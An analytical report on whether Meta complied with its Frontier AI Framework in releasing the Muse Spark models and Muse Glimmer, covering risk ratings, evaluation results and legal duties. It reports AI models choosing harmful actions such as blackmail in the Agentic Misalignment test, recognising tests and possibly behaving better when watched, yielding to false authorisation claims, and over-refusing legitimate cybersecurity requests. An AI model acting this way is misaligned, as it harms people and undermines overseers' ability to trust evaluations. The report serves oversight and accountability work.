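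The public can't tell from an API-only release whether Meta followed the Framework. Meta could have tested the model and found that an open release would leave too much risk, or it could have broken the Framework by skipping the tests and chosen an API for the revenue. Even an early decision to stay closed is compatible with the rules, because staff choose a planned type of release at the start of the process, before most of the testing.

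Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if Meta publishes its assessment and explains how the type of release affected it. In the second version, Meta promised to update a model's preparedness report promptly when the model moves from a closed deployment to an open release, so outsiders can look for that update for Muse Spark Open.

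## Has Meta followed its rules since it rewrote them in 2026?

Meta published its rewrite of the Framework, dated 7 April 2026, on 8 April, the day it launched Muse Spark. It called the new version "more rigorous" in a post that day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Most of the changes make the rules stricter. The main exception, which the post left out, is that Meta no longer promises to stop developing a model it rates critical.

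### What Meta loosened and tightened

| | First version (February 2025) | Second version (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for high risk | Significant uplift, but the model does not enable a threat scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Rule for high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Test for critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
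| Rule for critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | Named officers |

The change to the high-risk rule is smaller than it looks, because both versions of the framework allow Meta to release a high-risk model once safeguards have lowered the risk to moderate. Meta did replace one specific limit, that only a core research team could have access to a high-risk model, with a promise of "heightened access controls."

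The rule for critical models is weaker than it was. In its table of thresholds, Meta allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so it would still have to stop if it could not achieve that, but it no longer states this directly in the rule. The rule is also partly circular, because a model can be classed as critical for posing a risk that Meta cannot mitigate, and Meta's prescribed response is to mitigate that risk.

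Meta tightened the tests. A model now substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor", so evaluators no longer have to conclude that the attacker would have failed without it. This mostly closes the gap in the first version, which could give a dangerous model a low rating because a rival had already released a similar one. In the cyber scenarios, Meta now compares cost and speed with what attackers could manage without any frontier AI. Meta did not say how large a factor has to be to count as material.

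Loss of control means people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta looks for two ways this could begin. It might lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, or the ability to monitor the model in use.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now assign the rating, and the Chief AI Officer must approve releases. This makes it clear who is responsible, but Meta had also put its Chief AI Officer in charge of building the models. Under a whistleblowing protocol that Meta was still developing, reports of non-compliance would go to these two officers and an internal governance team.

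Meta promised to justify each change to the policy in a change log. In the log, Meta lists the changes but gives no reason for softening the critical rule.

### Promises that outsiders can check

The second version contains four duties that leave public evidence, or should:

- Meta will publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed, "in a timely manner".
- It will update the report promptly if circumstances change the risk, for example when it opens a closed model.
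- It will publish a model spec, a description of how it intends its models to behave, and then test models against it.
- Before releasing weights, it will train the model further in dangerous skills to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it.

The last of these covers the kind of test that Meta left out for Code World Model. Each report should also contain the risk ratings, results for comparable models, evidence that the safeguards work and the reasons for release. Meta can remove trade secrets, but should explain what it removed when it can do so safely.

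Meta's rules leave it some discretion. They leave "timely" undefined, set no deadline for the model spec, and require a new report for an updated model only if the update is significant.

### The first Muse Spark assessment

Before safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark high only in the chemical and biological domain, and moderate or lower in cybersecurity and loss of control.

The report is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch, although Meta had referred to it on launch day as if it were finished. If it first came out on 28 April, people used the model for almost three weeks before Meta published the full evidence that its safeguards worked, and Meta considered the model high risk without those safeguards. That delay stretches the meaning of "timely" but does not clearly break the rule.

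The high rating is easy to understand given that Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the virology troubleshooting test, on which human experts scored 22%. Meta also tested Muse Spark on "bottlenecks", the obstacles that usually stop real attackers. It scored 66.7% on chemical threats and 50.0% on biological threats, compared with 53.3% and 56.3% for an unnamed open model. Both models scored 92.0% on carrying out an operation.

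Under the first version, that comparison could have lowered Muse Spark's rating, because a model that anyone could download was already about as capable. Meta rated Muse Spark high anyway, so the new test seems to have affected the result.

Muse Spark was weaker at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the Cybench challenges on a single attempt, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, CyScenarioBench, it completed none of the attacks on simulated networks.

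The most awkward result came from Agentic Misalignment, a test in which the model manages email at a fictional company and can protect itself or its goals only by doing harm, such as blackmail. Muse Spark did harm in 47.7% of runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In the second version, Meta gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate.

Meta published that limit on the day it launched Muse Spark, so it may have chosen the number with the model's score in mind, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The limit would not have blocked the release anyway, because it applies only to models that reach certain levels of skill in coding or covert action, and Meta judged that Muse Spark had not reached them.

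### Apollo Research's finding

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than it does with real users.

Meta published the finding along with its response. In a follow-up study, it found evidence that awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. It suggested that the model may have recognised some tests because their materials were public.

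That is a reasonable defence of the chemical and biological rating, which depends on what the model can do, but it is less reassuring for tests of how the model tends to behave, such as Agentic Misalignment. Apollo was assessing the model, so outsiders can't tell from its finding whether Meta's staff followed the company's procedures.

### Muse Spark 1.1 against Meta's own numbers

Muse Spark 1.1 is the best test of the new rules, because Meta sold access to it through an API and published its evaluation report on launch day, 9 July 2026. The API now let outside developers connect the model to their own tools and write standing instructions for it. Meta treated this as the riskiest way to use the model and focused its assessment on it.

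The main change from Muse Spark was that Meta now treated the model as high risk for cybersecurity before safeguards, as it already did for chemical and biological risk. Loss of control stayed at moderate or lower. After safeguards, all three risks were moderate or lower.

| Test | Meta's stated level | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, safe responses | At least 80% | 97.7% |
| BioTIER under attack, safe responses | At least 40% | 96.8% |
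| MASK, honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | At most 50% | 1.1% |
| Simple hacking challenges, ten attempts each | 75% in any category triggers harder tests | 97.0% on Cybench |
| Hard software engineering tasks | More than half solved triggers harder tests | 24 of 42 |

BioTIER is a set of prompts about dangerous biology, and both refusals and harmless answers count as safe responses. The deployed model easily met both of Meta's criteria. GPT-5.5 scored 69.2% without attacks and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.7%, so neither would have met the 80% standard.

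The result under attack is slightly harder to interpret. Meta requires 40% safe responses "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set, but it published only an average for the whole set, which can hide a single attack that works well. If Meta gave each attack equal weight, though, a model that averaged 96.8% could have failed only if there were at least nineteen attacks. This is true whether Meta meant 40% safe responses to each attack separately or 40% of prompts getting safe responses under every attack. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the model's answers.

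Muse Spark 1.1 passed the simple cybersecurity challenges, which obliged Meta to run harder ones. The model completed one of ten simulated network attacks, and only once in twenty attempts. It also built working exploits for 5 of 869 known vulnerabilities in real software, within two hours each. The second version of the framework describes high risk as "reliable and consistent success" on realistic challenges, so Meta could probably have argued for a moderate rating, but it chose the high rating.

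Meta set a passing score for BioTIER but not for its cyber safeguards, so outsiders have less basis for judging the safeguards. To test them, Meta ran an automated attacker that repeatedly rewrote 254 severe requests and the developer's instructions. It counted an attack as successful if any of three answers broke the rules. The deployed model failed on 3.9% of the requests. Meta judged that this result and its monitoring of users were good enough for a moderate rating.

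Because of its safeguards, the deployed model refused 11.7% of legitimate cybersecurity requests in ordinary conversations, while the three rival models each refused 2.2% or less.

The coding result triggered further tests for loss of control. On a set of 20 AI research tasks, Muse Spark 1.1 beat published expert results on seven but did poorly on others. Meta concluded that the model could not yet automate AI research reliably.

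The model's score on Agentic Misalignment had fallen from 47.7% to 1.1%, but in 75% of runs it voiced suspicion that it was being tested. It did harm in 0.3% of those runs and 4.1% of the rest. Even 4.1% is far below the limit, so suspicion alone doesn't explain why it passed. But Meta could count only suspicions that appeared in written reasoning, and the model may have had others. On tests of dangerous capabilities, it voiced suspicion only 2.2% of the time.

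Both versions of the framework would have permitted the release, but the first would have required less of Meta. GPT-5.5 had already built exploits for 129 of the 869 vulnerabilities, so Muse Spark 1.1 would not have uniquely enabled such an attack, and its uplift over existing models might have looked small. Meta could probably have rated the model's cyber risk moderate even without safeguards. It also would not have had to test for loss of control or publish a report.

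### Muse Spark Contemplating

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, covers a version of Muse Spark in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. The report gives this version the same ratings as Muse Spark, both before and after safeguards.

Meta repeated only some of the earlier tests. It did not repeat the tests of hacking with tools, because people could use the model only through a chat window and could not add their own tools. It also left out the tests of malicious fine-tuning, because users could not get the weights. The second version of the framework allows Meta to fit its tests to the planned release, so both omissions seem acceptable.

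A third is more questionable. Meta wrote that the model "may show similar risks" for the development of new biological weapons, but put off a full assessment until a future deployment called for one. The model already had a high rating, so a full assessment was unlikely to change whether it needed safeguards. But Meta still released the model without fully assessing one of the three catastrophic outcomes its policy lists in that domain.

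The July API release gave users the tools that had been missing. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 on biological design software, where it scored 55.2 out of 100, up from 39.2 for Muse Spark. But Meta based the high rating on the other two outcomes and gave no separate conclusion about new biological weapons.

### Muse Glimmer's exemption

Muse Glimmer matters more than its size suggests because Meta released its weights. Meta says in its model card that Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the second version of the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning open models, reproduces the card in *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

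A model counts as frontier if it is trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It also counts if it is likely to be more capable in a risk domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

Meta's exemption looks correct based on the published figures. Glimmer scored below Muse Spark on all six chemical and biological tests in the card, including 37.0% compared with 49.7% on virology troubleshooting. It is also very unlikely to have reached the computing threshold by itself. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 30 billion parameters would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach it.

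Meta therefore did not have to produce a preparedness report or run a fine-tuning test for Glimmer. It still ran chemical and biological tests "as a matter of prudence", and rated the model's risk as moderate or lower. Glimmer performed about as well as other open models of its size and worse than Kimi K3, a larger open model, on every test. Meta took this as a sign that the release was unlikely to enable new threats.

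Meta did not test Glimmer directly for cyber risk or loss of control. It inferred moderate ratings for both because Muse Spark had received them and Glimmer was broadly weaker. That inference is sensible for raw ability, but Muse Spark was a closed model, and Meta had counted the model's refusals and monitoring as further protection against cyber misuse. People who download Glimmer can remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring.

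Glimmer's card mentions no test of malicious fine-tuning, although Meta lists fine-tuning as one of the uses of the full weights. Meta had also reported no such test for Code World Model the year before. Its policy now required the test for open frontier models, but the definition of "frontier" excluded Glimmer.

The definition is weak because Meta could openly release a model slightly weaker than Muse Spark and have no duty to test it or report on it. Muse Spark was high risk without safeguards, so a slightly weaker model might be too, and safeguards are easiest to remove from openly released models. Glimmer is probably far enough below Muse Spark for this not to matter much, but a later model might not be.

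### Muse Spark Open, Wonder and Ember

Meta can't use the same exemption for Muse Spark Open. It is based on Muse Spark 1.2, a successor to models that Meta had rated high risk before safeguards, so it should count as frontier. Before releasing the weights in October, Meta should have trained the model in dangerous skills and measured the result. It should also have updated its preparedness report promptly. Meta said the model met its thresholds, but that statement can't replace the testing or the report because it doesn't show what Meta tested.

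Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full should also count, since Meta introduced them as its most capable models. They should each have a preparedness report, or share one. It is less clear whether Muse Ember, a cheaper model, needs a report. It does if it is at least as advanced as Muse Spark in a risk domain, but if it is weaker, Meta could treat it like Glimmer.

The Muse reports from April, June and July predate all of these releases, so they are not evidence that Meta met its duties for any of them.

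### The model spec

The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 includes something close to a model spec, which lists principles such as honesty and accepting correction from Meta, along with tests of how well the model follows them. Meta built 437 scenarios designed to push the model into breaking a principle, ran each six times and counted only the worst result. The model broke a principle in about 19% of scenarios, often by refusing several times and then giving in after someone claimed to have authorisation.

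This is useful evidence, and some of it is unflattering to Meta. But the list gives each principle only a phrase or two, while Meta's graders worked from fuller definitions. Meta promised a spec describing how each frontier model should behave in different settings, and the list falls short of that. Meta did not break its policy by lacking a full spec in July, because it had set no deadline.

### Whether the law requires Meta to comply

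California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about whether they have done so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Meta easily meets the revenue test, so whether the law covers it depends on how much computation it has used in training. The second version of the framework uses the same computing threshold, and its whistleblowing section closely follows the wording of the law, which suggests that Meta expected the law to apply to it.

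If it is, Meta may have published the first Muse Spark report too late. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. The report came twenty days after release, which would be too late if Muse Spark was above the computing threshold, unless what Meta published at launch was enough. Glimmer would probably be exempt from both the law's reporting rules and Meta's own.

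Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, so refusing to sign did not break the Act or the Framework. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has not agreed to provide these documents under the code.
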